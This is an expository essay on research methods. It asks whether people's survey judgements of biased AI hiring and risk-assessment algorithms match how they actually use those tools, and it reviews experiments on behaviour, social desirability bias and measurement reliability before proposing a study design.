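A third group of workers saw the formula, including the deduction for men, before they chose. Of these workers, 51% chose the algorithm, which is not significantly different from the 47% who chose it without seeing the formula, and men and women responded alike. If a visible penalty for one gender had bothered people much, fewer of them should have chosen the algorithm, at least among the men. But perhaps some workers did not grasp what the formula implied, or they liked knowing how they would be judged.

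People deciding whether to use an algorithm are always comparing it with an alternative. In the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, participants who disapproved of the biased algorithm also tended to think that humans were more biased. Someone who held both views could call the algorithm unfair and still choose it over a manager without contradicting herself.

Another part of the experiment shows that an unrelated motive can easily look like an objection to algorithms. Acting as managers, 754 other participants made 20 hiring decisions and then said whether they wanted to hand these decisions over to the algorithm. Only 34% did so, although the algorithm was more accurate on average. Among managers who first learned how many of their own decisions had been correct, the figure was 50%. Many of the others had apparently kept control because they overestimated their own judgment rather than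 because they thought the algorithm was unfair.

In an experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants chose whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute money. More than 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants rated the decisions made by humans more highly. The two results are compatible because the ratings concerned the decisions themselves, not who should make them. A researcher who had collected only one of these measures could have misjudged which decision-maker people favoured.

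### Following biased recommendations

In most workplaces, people get an algorithm's advice and decide what to do with it, rather than choosing between a human and an algorithm. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how 528 Americans used advice from a simulated AI system when screening job applicants.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them White and two from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers check whether participants were paying attention and helped disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships of student and heritage groups indicated each applicant's race.

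Participants completed the first round without AI. In the other three, in random order, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. A severely biased system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate version, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White applicants, and used either those rates or the same rates with the groups swapped. The table gives the results for well-paid, high-status jobs.

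| AI recommendations | Estimated chance that a participant chose more White applicants than others |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75% |
| Severely favour White applicants | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% |

The 90% figure is the share of choices that included more White applicants, not the White share of those invited to interview. The researchers discarded rounds in which someone picked the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice consisted of two people from one group and one from the other. With severely biased advice, the White share of those invited therefore rose from about 50% to about 63%. That is a large effect for a single screening step, but every choice counted had to include at least one applicant from each group.

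The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study did not knowingly accept a racist system. They were told only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time, so some may never have noticed the bias. Those who did could follow the advice without choosing anyone worse, because the four main applicants were equally qualified. The applicants were also fictional, and the participants' pay of $8.65 did not depend on their choices. In the hiring vignette, by contrast, respondents read that an investigation has already found racial bias. Someone could honestly condemn that algorithm and still follow a similar one whose bias nobody had pointed out.

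The researchers also asked participants about the quality and importance of the recommendations, but not their fairness. These opinions did not always match behaviour. People who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other group than when they had no AI. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by only 4% on average when it followed common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis and need repeating. Participants' stated beliefs about the competence of different racial groups did not help predict their choices.

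Observers can also affect this behaviour. Almog (2026) points out that AI use at work is often visible or trackable, so employees have reason to worry about how it makes them look.

### When accuracy pays

An earlier experiment gave participants a financial reason to use an algorithm well. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants released before trial would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. The defendants were real, and their cases had ended years earlier, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Each participant estimated the likelihood for 25 defendants, from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen group also saw the score from a risk assessment algorithm, which did not use race or gender.

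Participants received $2 plus up to 8 cents for each prediction, depending on this reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

People predicted how likely a defendant was to break the terms of release, and they earned a larger reward the closer their prediction was to the outcome (1 if the defendant broke the terms, 0 if not). For a defendant who did not break them, a prediction of 0% earned the full reward of 1, a prediction of 50% earned 0.75 and a prediction of 100% earned nothing. People who saw the algorithm's score did better on average (0.786) than people who did not (0.756), but worse than the algorithm itself (0.807).

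To see how much the scores influenced people, Green and Chen compared average predictions for the same defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average prediction by people who did not see the algorithm's score, t is the average by those who did, and r is the score. If people predict 30% without the score, the algorithm gives 50%, and people who see that score predict 42%, the influence is (42 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, so participants gave the algorithm slightly more weight than their own judgment.

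When the algorithm's score was higher than people's own predictions, it influenced them more for Black defendants (0.68) than for White defendants (0.54). When the score was lower, race made no difference to its influence. Participants also went above the algorithm's score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about White defendants. This second gap seems to have come from features such as prior convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. Once Green and Chen accounted for these, race had no significant relationship with how far people departed from the score.

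These results complicate the idea that following an algorithm shows approval of it. The same participants gave its advice more weight when it raised the estimated risk of a Black defendant than when it raised that of a White one. The payment scheme also encouraged them to think about accuracy and did not reward fairness. Still, anyone who objected to the algorithm could have ignored it and lost very little money. Of the participants who described their strategy, those who always followed the algorithm earned an average reward of 0.81 and those who ignored it earned 0.77, a difference of about 8 cents over 25 predictions.

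Unlike most behavioural studies, this one also asked participants how fair the algorithm was. Their answers had no significant relationship with its actual fairness. Green and Chen measured actual fairness as the gap between Black and White defendants in false positives, meaning people whom the algorithm rated as likely to break the terms of release but who did not. This test was rough, because it relied on the 25 defendants each participant happened to see. Participants were more accurate about their own behaviour, as those who said the algorithm had influenced them more had generally followed it more closely.

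### When people overrule the algorithm, or know that it may be biased

Judges often overrule algorithms. In 2011, Kentucky required courts to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. Green and Chen report that the algorithm recommended immediate release without bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed the recommendations of a widely used risk assessment 70% of the time, while other studies found that judges often overrode algorithms.

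We can learn little about fairness from rates like these alone. A judge may override an algorithm because she thinks it is unfair to Black defendants, because she knows something about the case that the algorithm does not take into account, or because she fears the blame if someone she releases commits a crime. Low rates of change can be misleading too. In one laboratory study that the review cites, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, but people who already agree with the advice have no reason to change their predictions.

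Observing what people do after they have been warned about bias would be more revealing. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people without legal expertise such a warning. Participants decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers gave each criminal history to four invented people: a White woman, a White man, a Black woman and a Black man. Differences in how participants treated these groups would therefore come from the participants, not the criminal histories.

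The recommendations were balanced. A random number generator produced the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low, so they did not describe a real fault in the AI. Participants' decisions were significantly less biased by ethnicity and sex when they had both recommendations and charts than when they decided alone. But adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than balanced recommendations alone, so most of the improvement may have come from the recommendations rather than the charts. With only 48 participants, the study provides little evidence about a difference that small.

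### Paying for a better algorithm

None of these choices shows how much someone cares about fairness. A participant who would give up 5 cents for a fairer algorithm and one who would give up $5 might both choose it when it is free.

Researchers have measured what people will pay for one algorithm over another, though not in a case of racial bias. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), participants chose among lotteries ranked by an algorithm. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by the participant's preferences, while the other favoured the platform and led people to choose lotteries worth less on average. After ten rounds with each, participants could pay to change the probability of getting each algorithm in the last ten rounds. The amounts they would pay for the better recommendations varied widely but were positive.

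The participants in this experiment paid to stop an algorithm from costing them money, so the result reflects self-interest. The same method could measure concern for fairness if the biased algorithm harmed someone else. Researchers could let participants give up part of their bonus so that a stranger would face a less biased algorithm, and measure their objection by the amount they gave up.

People can give up accuracy instead of money to make an algorithm fairer. An algorithm that narrows the gap between groups may predict less well overall. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) used a conjoint experiment to study when Americans would accept this trade-off. But choices in conjoint experiments usually have no consequences, so people can say they would sacrifice accuracy without having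 to live with worse predictions.

### Working for an algorithm

People who dislike how an algorithm treats workers can refuse to work for it or put in less effort. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired American workers and tracked both their behaviour and their opinions.

In February 2023, researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.80 to complete a survey on social issues. Among unrelated questions, they asked how much the workers supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a person for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps. The researchers then invited the workers to do one of two further jobs: cataloguing short texts for $1, or rating comments for $3. They said the second job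 suited people good at "seeing the bigger picture", so that workers would want it for both the pay and the compliment.

Three days later, the workers received a link that told them which job they had got. The experiment varied three things at random:

- **The decision-maker.** Some workers read that a computer algorithm had assessed them and assigned the job. Others read that a named member of the hiring team, Daniel or Danielle, had done so.
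- **The decision.** Some workers got the better-paid job, while others learned that they were less suitable for it.
- **The content of the work.** Some workers read experts' comments on the benefits of AI, some read comments on its harms, and others read predictions about fashion.

Whatever the job was called, each worker read eight comments and rated them on a scale from very negative to very positive. This let Margalit and Raviv compare how people performed identical work for a human and for an algorithm.

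Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort than those assigned by a person. They were also less likely to spot the one comment whose tone was the opposite of the other seven, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. When invited to comment on the decision, some of them complained. "An algorithm doesn't know me personally," one wrote. Workers reported their own satisfaction, but the researchers measured effort from records such as time spent and number of clicks.

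Four to seven days after the job, the same workers received an invitation to another survey, which again asked about algorithms in public policy. It appeared to come from a different employer, had a different design and did not mention the earlier work. As with the obfuscated follow-ups in research on immigration, workers therefore had little reason to shape their answers to suit the first employer or to match any complaints they had made. Of the 2,375 workers invited to the study, 1,502 completed this last survey.

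Working for an algorithm had no detectable effect on workers' support for algorithms in public policy. The estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 points on an index of that support. Even the largest is compatible with a true effect of no more than about 0.025 points, while reading positive comments about AI raised support by about 0.044. Being turned down for the better job by an algorithm made no difference either. More than 73% of workers in the algorithm group correctly said that an algorithm had assigned them, so they had not simply missed who their boss was. Opinions had not changed straight after the job, so there was no early effect that had faded by the follow-up.

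This is strong evidence that people can react to an algorithm in their own lives without changing their views on public policy, but weaker evidence about whether survey answers are sincere, because the behaviour and the opinions concerned different things. A worker may resent an algorithm that denies her $2 and still think software could decide where to put street lights. The researchers suggest that workers may not connect the two, or that they judge public policy by its effects on society rather than by their own experience. The experiment also gave workers no reason to think the algorithmic boss discriminated against any group.

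Refusing to apply for a job is a more drastic response. Irlenbusch and co-authors (2026) found that fewer people applied when a large language model took part in assessing candidates, even if a human was also involved, and that this deterred women more than men. The effect came from candidates who were less competitive by temperament. Among these candidates, the women received the best evaluations of any group when AI alone assessed them, but they underestimated themselves and applied least often. They may therefore have stayed away more because they lacked confidence than because they thought the AI was unfair. Gender transparency, which the experiment also varied, had no effect.

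### Signing and donating

At the end of a survey, researchers could invite participants to sign a petition against biased hiring software or donate part of their payment to an organisation that campaigns against it. Either measure would show whether people who rate an algorithm as unfair will also act against it. Grigorieff and colleagues counted petition signatures in their research on immigration, but comparable studies of unfair algorithms are hard to find.

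Adding a signature takes almost no effort, so a person who exaggerates her disapproval in a survey might also sign to look or feel principled. A donation from her own earnings is a more demanding test, but it would also measure her attitude to the organisation. Someone who cares about civil rights might donate without having a firm view on hiring software, and someone who strongly objects to the software might not donate because she needs the money.

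### Has anyone combined behaviour with a message about racial injustice?

To test survey answers like those in the hiring study directly, researchers would need to have the same people rate an algorithm's fairness and make decisions that involve it, and to randomly assign some of them to read about racial injustice. None of the experiments above did all of this. Green and Chen recorded both ratings and behaviour but did not include a message about racial injustice. Lima and colleagues' 2025 studies included the message and the ratings but did not measure behaviour. Among the more recent behavioural studies, Wilson and colleagues asked about the AI's quality rather than its fairness, and Daish and colleagues assessed fairness from participants' decisions. Other researchers may have combined all three elements, but this has not become a standard design.

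In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before they screened job applicants, while the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and companies use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking it first probably made participants think about race. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to prefer Black applicants for high-status jobs. The effect of task order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no single comparison was significant. They also do not report that taking the test first made people follow the biased AI less closely, which would be more relevant here.

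In the field experiment, the negative comments about AI included a warning that it can produce racially discriminatory outputs even without using race. About a quarter of the workers who read the negative comments named those on racial discrimination and unfairness as the most persuasive. Reading the negative comments made workers 8 percentage points less likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, but had little effect on their views about parole. Workers gave these opinions in the later survey, so the shift lasted for days and did not depend on expecting an employer's approval. But the warning about race was only one of several comments, and it concerned what AI might do in future, not the history of discrimination. The experiment also measured workers' behaviour towards a different algorithm, which had assigned them a job and which nobody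 had accused of racial bias.

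## Is behaviour a truer measure of attitudes than survey answers?

Behaviour is usually better evidence of what people will do than survey answers are, but it can be worse evidence of what they think is right. Employers turn away applicants they said they would hire, and students promise charities more than they give. But people also act against views they sincerely hold, because they are busy, because the alternative looks worse or because someone is watching.

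### What employers say and whom they call

For *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2002) sent young men to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee with invented résumés, some of which revealed a drug conviction. Some months later, she surveyed the same employers by telephone and described an applicant with similar qualifications and a conviction for the same crime. She told some employers that he was White and others that he was Black.

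| Applicant with a drug conviction | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who said they were somewhat or very likely to hire him | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| Employers who called the real applicant back | 17% | 5% |

Employers usually call back several people for each job, so we would expect them to call more applicants than they would hire. But the real applicants had rivals, while Chad had none. To allow for this, Pager used White applicants without a conviction as a baseline. Only 34% of employers called them back. White applicants with a conviction were called back at 50% of that rate, and Black applicants with a conviction at just under 15% of it. With this correction, the survey answers are fairly close for White applicants but still greatly overstate the chances of Black applicants.

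The survey also failed to detect the effect of race, even though each employer heard about either a White or a Black Chad and so could not compare the two. Pager suggests that employers may still have suppressed a negative reaction to the Black applicant, perhaps without realising it.

Individual employers' answers did not predict their callbacks either. Among employers who took part in both stages, about 7% called back an applicant with a conviction, whether they had said they were likely or unlikely to hire one. This comparison rests on only 11 callbacks, and the person who answered the telephone may not have been the one who read the applications.

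Pager and Lincoln Quillian published the comparison in 2005. Pager says in Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* that the results cast doubt on what surveys imply about people's *relative* chances of being hired. This is troubling for vignette experiments because researchers often trust the difference between groups even when they accept that the level of answers may be wrong.

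The employers may have answered honestly. More than 70% said they would not hire someone convicted of a violent or property crime, so many were willing to say openly that they would reject ex-offenders. Their answers were also inaccurate about checking references, a much less sensitive subject. In the survey, 61% said they always checked references and 14% said they did so before interviews, but only four of the 350 employers telephoned a reference during the first stage of the study, or 4.7% of the 85 who called someone back. Pager blames faulty memory and variation from case to case rather than concealment.

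Survey answers can also be more prejudiced than behaviour. Pager describes a study by Richard LaPiere, a Stanford professor who drove across the United States with a young Chinese couple in 1930. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the owners to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than 90% of the 128 who replied said no. The owners are unlikely to have been hiding tolerance to look good. They may have pictured a stereotype when they read the letter, whereas earlier they had met two actual customers accompanied by a professor.

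### Claimed and real donations

Hiring decisions involve so many considerations that it is hard to isolate the effect of wanting to look good. Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) used a simpler setting in *Inference from Biased Polls*. They asked 187 students at the University of Arkansas about eight actions, such as giving $1 to a children's hospital. About half the students made real choices. For each of them, the researchers carried out one decision picked at random, so a student who chose to donate could lose $1 of a $5 payment. The others only said what they would do. A separate group of 39 students rated, from 0 to 10, how positively they and others would feel about each action.

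| Action | Said they would | Did | Gap (points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to St. Jude children's hospital | 75.0% | 61.5% | +13.5 | 9.2 |
| Give to the local public radio station | 31.3% | 26.4% | +4.9 | 6.1 |
| Give to the Republican National Committee | 20.8% | 7.7% | +13.1 | 4.7 |
| Give to the Democratic National Committee | 25.0% | 12.1% | +12.9 | 4.5 |
| Take $1 from a planned charity donation | 6.3% | 12.1% | −5.8 | 4.1 |
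| Give to Donald Trump's campaign | 17.7% | 11.0% | +6.7 | 3.8 |
| Give to Joe Biden's campaign | 8.3% | 3.3% | +5.0 | 3.7 |
| Steal $1 from another participant | 19.8% | 25.3% | −5.5 | 2.2 |

Students overstated their generosity and understated their dishonesty, even though they answered privately online. The gap between answers and behaviour tended to be larger for actions the raters approved of, rising by 3.1 points for each standard deviation of approval. Each group had fewer than 100 students, so the individual gaps are imprecise. For example, the gap for the children's hospital could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 27 points.

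Approval is not the only possible cause. In all eight cases, students overstated how often they would make the choice that left them with less money, whether by giving money away or by turning it down. They might have thought less carefully about a dollar that was not at stake. Approval also doesn't easily explain why students exaggerated their donations to political parties and candidates, all of which the raters scored below the middle of the scale. Brownback and colleagues point out that a party's supporters may exaggerate even if most people dislike the party. Still, a gap between hypothetical and real choices can reflect both cost and social desirability bias, and this experiment cannot fully separate them.

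The researchers then asked 271 students to guess how many people had made each real choice. Before their final guesses, some students saw a sample of the real choices and others saw a sample of the claims. Those who saw claims were rightly more sceptical, but they did not discount the most exaggerated claims any more than the other claims. Still, seeing the claims made their final guesses more accurate than their first ones. Biased answers can contain useful information, but readers of a survey should not expect to correct the bias by intuition.

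### When surveys get it right

Surveys predicted behaviour much better in Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, and voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with survey answers from 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. The survey took place in 2014, more than ten years after the last referendum.

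In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Swiss law prohibits discrimination by origin, so people might want to hide this preference in a survey. Only some of the survey formats detected it.

The most successful format was a paired conjoint design, which showed two invented applicants side by side in a table and asked respondents to accept or reject each one. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Across all 21 effects compared, its estimates differed from those in the real votes by 2 points on average and 9 at most. The least successful format for this sample was a single vignette, a paragraph about one applicant. Responses to it showed no significant effect of origin, even though it looked most like the real leaflets.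 It is also the format closest to the hiring vignette that Lima and colleagues used.

Even the best format underestimated the rejection rate. Its results implied that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. A survey can therefore show which features people object to while understating how often they object.

Researchers in AI fairness have relied on this result. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, asked 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose which of two invented people should receive or lose a service such as affordable housing. They partly justify this method by citing the 2-point accuracy of the Swiss survey. But their participants had to choose one person from each pair, and the Swiss version with a forced choice was less accurate, missing by 4 points on average and 21 at worst. The Swiss researchers also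 surveyed people who had voted on real applicants, while most Mechanical Turk workers have never allocated housing. Hannan and colleagues found that participants almost always ignored race when it was stated, but that racial bias still entered their choices indirectly, through matters connected with the criminal justice system.

### Why did the same approach fail in hiring?

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tried to give surveys a fairer test than Pager had. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to an online survey and showed them nearly identical applicants, with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. The 480 employers who completed it rated eight applicants each, then saw all eight on one page and chose whom to invite.

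In real life, applicants with Turkish names received 7 percentage points fewer invitations than those with German names, but in the survey the difference was 0.1 points. To test whether social desirability, the obvious explanation, caused this gap, the researchers also examined a less sensitive trait, having dropped out of higher education. Dropouts did slightly better than other school leavers in real life (by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance) but 5 points worse in the survey. Since there is little shame in preferring either group, something besides social desirability must have distorted the answers.

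Forster and Neugebauer also gave the employers a social desirability scale. The survey did not detect the penalty for Turkish names even among employers with low scores or among those who took longest to answer. Only 16% of the employers had completed the survey, but limiting the field results to those employers did not bring them closer to the survey results.

Several differences could explain why the Swiss survey worked and the hiring surveys did not.

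Hainmueller and colleagues repeated their survey with students and staff at a Zurich university, using the forced-choice format. These participants did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and the estimates differed from the real effects by up to 28 points. Asking the wrong people can clearly ruin a prediction, but the German survey failed even though 94% of its respondents helped to choose apprentices.

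Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made respondents more careful. In the single vignettes, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the paired conjoint design. Accepting everyone is the easiest response, but it is also the most tolerant, so some of these people may have been trying not to look prejudiced. Attention is unlikely to explain the German results, because those employers compared applicants on one page and those who took longer did no better.

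Survey answers may predict behaviour better when the act resembles answering a survey. A secret vote does, because someone reads a short description and privately marks yes or no, with almost no personal consequences. An employer deciding whether to interview someone has to consider other applicants, colleagues and the time an interview takes. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may predict decisions that demand little, such as forwarding an email, better than those that demand more. An older review by Schuman and Johnson, which Pager cites, fits this explanation. Correlations between attitudes and behaviour were above 0.85 in studies of voting but close to zero in studies of racial attitudes.

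People may not always know why they discriminate. A voter who rejects someone for being Turkish probably does, but a recruiter who skims an application and moves on may not, and so cannot report the reason in a survey. Pager suggests that meeting a Black applicant in person may trigger anxiety or stereotypes that a description does not. The German employers discriminated after reading emails, without meeting the applicants, but an unconscious reaction to a name could have a similar effect. Neither study tested this directly.

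Similarity seems the most convincing of these explanations, although no experiment has varied it alone. If it is correct, people's ratings of a biased hiring algorithm should predict how they would vote on a law to ban it better than they predict how a busy recruiter would use it.

### Behaviour has an audience too

Measuring behaviour instead of survey answers does not remove people's wish to look good. In Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin's study of anti-immigration views, participants decided whether to have money donated to an anti-immigration organisation. Fewer agreed when other people might find out than when the decision was private, so the same action with the same money gave two different estimates of public opinion.

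A simple rule shows how an audience can mislead. Suppose someone donates if

v + s > c

Here v is how much she values the cause, s is how much she values looking or feeling generous, and c is the cost, all in dollars. Ann values a campaign against biased algorithms at $0.40 and the good impression at $0.70, so she gives $1. Beth values the campaign at $0.80 and does not care how she looks, so she keeps her dollar. Ann appears more committed, although Beth values the cause twice as much. In a survey, c is close to zero, so both women can say they support the campaign.

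Defenders of behavioural measures can reply that researchers have ways to reduce the problem. A higher cost discourages people who only want to make a good impression, though some will pay a lot to make one. Privacy reduces the part of s that depends on other people, but not the part that depends on self-image. Researchers can also observe people who do not know they are in a study, as with the employers in Milwaukee and Germany. Covert observation is the strongest reply, but it requires deceiving people and taking up their time. Employers also have to consider colleagues and anti-discrimination laws, so their choices don't purely reflect their beliefs even when they don't know they are being studied.

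### Can one choice measure an attitude?

A measure is reliable if it ranks people in much the same way each time. Behavioural tasks in psychology are often less reliable than questionnaires. A person's result can depend on mood, noise, distractions or luck, and many tasks record too few responses for these influences to average out. An unreliable task will correlate only weakly with a survey even if both measure the same attitude:

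observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of task)

Suppose the true correlation between disapproving of biased algorithms and avoiding them is 0.6. If the survey has a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural task only 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.31. They might conclude that most people do not mean what they say, when the correlation is low mainly because the task is unreliable. Pager's audit measured each employer's behaviour only once, which she acknowledges could have weakened the link between survey answers and callbacks.

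The obvious remedy is to record more choices. If a single choice has a reliability of r, the combined reliability of k similar choices is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.1, one choice reveals almost nothing about a person, but 20 choices have a combined reliability of 0.69, which would raise the observed correlation in the example above to about 0.47. Reliability matters less when researchers compare the averages of large, randomly assigned groups, because individual fluctuations mostly average out. An unreliable task could therefore still show whether a passage on discrimination changes behaviour, but not which respondents exaggerated their disapproval.

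A reliable task may still measure the wrong thing. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that, in French schools with many poor pupils, questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a behavioural task did. The best predictions came from teachers' answers about their pupils, which researchers had expected to be the worst measure. One explanation, from related research on self-control, is that questionnaire answers describe how people usually behave, while a task records how well they can perform at one moment. Similarly, a recruiter who knows that researchers are studying her decisions may be more careful than usual.

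### Judging a policy and making a choice

Even a perfect record of behaviour might not reveal what someone thinks is fair. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* compared ethicists with two other groups of professors on eight moral issues, including voting, eating meat and giving to charity. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues, such as vegetarianism and donations, but did not behave significantly better on any. A professor who eats meat despite thinking it is wrong may be weak-willed, or even a hypocrite, but her behaviour does not show that she lied about her view.

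The distinction matters for AI fairness because participants in the hiring study gave moral judgements, not predictions of what they would do if their own employer installed the algorithm. Forster and Neugebauer similarly advise great caution in using vignettes to predict behaviour, but recommend continuing to use them to study attitudes and moral judgements, the purpose vignettes were designed for.

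There is some truth in the objection that a judgement is not worth much if it never influences what a person does. A regulator who wants to know whether recruiters will catch a biased algorithm's mistakes should watch recruiters, however strongly they condemn bias in a survey. But to learn whether the public considers the algorithm legitimate, the regulator needs people's judgements and should not infer them from what employees do under a deadline. Behaviour can also reveal a judgement when the action expresses one, as a secret vote does.

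### A manager who condemns the tool and uses it

Suppose a manager reads the hiring vignette and gives the biased algorithm the lowest fairness rating. A week later, her company's own screening tool, which has the same bias, produces a shortlist of five people, and she interviews only those five. She may have exaggerated her disapproval in the survey, but many other explanations are possible, and each would lead to different predictions.

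| Why she may have accepted the shortlist | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| She did not know that this tool was biased, or did not notice. | She changes the list once a warning about the bias appears beside it. |
| She thinks the tool finds the best workers despite its bias. | She follows it less after learning that it predicts performance badly, even though its bias is the same. |
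| Accepting the list takes one click, while changing it takes an hour. | She changes it more often when both options take equal effort. |
| She thinks her own choices, or her colleagues', would be more biased. | She switches when the company offers a fairer tool that is just as accurate. |
| She fears that her boss will blame her if she overrules the tool and the new employee does badly. | She overrules it more often when her boss cannot see who made the decision. |
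| She thinks the company should scrap the tool, but that it is not her place to ignore it. | She votes to scrap it in a confidential staff ballot. |
| She was tired or distracted that day. | She usually changes biased shortlists when she reviews 20 of them over several weeks. |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. If the manager changes the list after a warning, she may not have known about the bias, or she may have realised that someone was checking. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving the same warning to managers whose decisions nobody else will see.

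The case for insincerity would be much stronger if she knew about the bias and repeatedly chose the biased tool when she could switch, privately and without effort, to a fairer one that was equally accurate. Even then, she might have changed her mind since the survey. Asking her to rate the tool again in private would help. Another harsh rating would conflict with her choices, while a milder one could mean either that she had changed her mind or that she had exaggerated in her first answer.

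The opposite behaviour would be just as hard to interpret. If she rejects the shortlist and invites three Black applicants whom the tool ranked low, she may be acting on the view she gave in the survey. But if she knows the company's lawyers review every hiring decision, she may only be protecting herself.

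## How could an experiment test whether survey answers about AI fairness are biased?

There are many possible reasons why a manager might condemn a biased tool and then use it. Researchers could rule some of them out by giving people the same choice under conditions that differ in one respect at a time. The proposed experiment below, which uses invented figures, randomly varies whether participants first read about historical discrimination, whether their choice has real consequences, and whether other people will hear about it.

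### The same choice in words and in deeds

The researchers first pay 400 online workers, half of them Black and half White, to take a short test and then do an hour of data entry. The workers agree in advance that a scoring tool may later use their test results to award $2 bonuses. Because the researchers know how well each worker did the data entry, they can check how often a tool picks the better worker.

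Other people then act as employers. Each employer is responsible for one Black and one White worker and chooses which of two tools will award the bonus. The employer earns $5 if the tool picks the better worker.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better worker when that worker is White | 90% | 60% |
| Picks the better worker when that worker is Black | 50% | 60% |
| Picks the better worker overall | 70% | 60% |
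| Employer's average earnings | $3.50 | $3.00 |

The better worker is Black in half of the pairs. Tool B treats both groups alike but costs the employer 50 cents on average. Employers see all these figures, so they don't have to guess which tool is biased or which is more accurate. The researchers would need to find two real tools like these by trying different scoring rules on the workers' results. If none fit, they should change the task rather than make up the figures.

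Half of the employers choose a tool for real. The others read the same description, say which tool they would choose and receive a fixed $3.25, so that both groups expect similar pay. Within each group, a random half first read the two paragraphs from the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, and the rest do not. The outcome is the share of employers who choose Tool B. Fairness ratings and hiring decisions are on different scales, but the researchers can directly compare, for example, 65% of one group saying they would choose Tool B with 50% of the other group choosing it.

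The researchers should ask about politics several days earlier, so that the passage cannot influence the answers.

### Why real money is not enough

The 15-point gap in that example could come from exaggeration or from the price of Tool B, which is free in the hypothetical version and costs 50 cents in the real one. Someone can sincerely prefer Tool B until she has to pay for it. The gaps between claims and choices that Brownback and colleagues found are ambiguous in the same way.

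Comparing the passage's effects when Tool B is free and when it costs money does not solve the problem. Suppose ten employers value Tool B's equal treatment at −40, −10, −5, 10, 20, 25, 60, 70, 80 and 90 cents, and the passage sincerely raises each value by 20 cents. When Tool B is free, everyone with a value above zero chooses it, so the passage raises the number who choose it from seven to nine. When it costs 50 cents, four people choose it with or without the passage. The effect disappears at the higher price even though nobody misreported anything. With other starting values, the effect could have been larger at the higher price.

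Researchers could vary the price of Tool B to see how quickly support for it falls as the price rises. For example, some employers could give up 10 cents for it and others 30 or 50. This requires more participants, and it still does not show whether people chose Tool B to look good.

### Adding an audience

A second manipulation changes how much people worry about their image. At the start, all employers agree to finish with a five-minute video call with two other participants. Before choosing, half of them learn that they will have to say on the call which tool they chose. The others learn that the call will be about something else and that nobody on it will know their choice. Picking Tool B for real costs an employer 50 cents in both groups, so if more people pick it when they expect to discuss their choice, cost cannot be the reason.

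The audience must be one that people care about, like the fellow students in Braghieri's experiment. A live conversation seems more likely to work than a warning on a screen. But a conversation may also make people think harder about their choice, so image concerns might not be the only cause of a change.

Choices people make in front of an audience are useful for comparison but a poor guide to their attitudes. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that public statements in Braghieri's experiment were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones.

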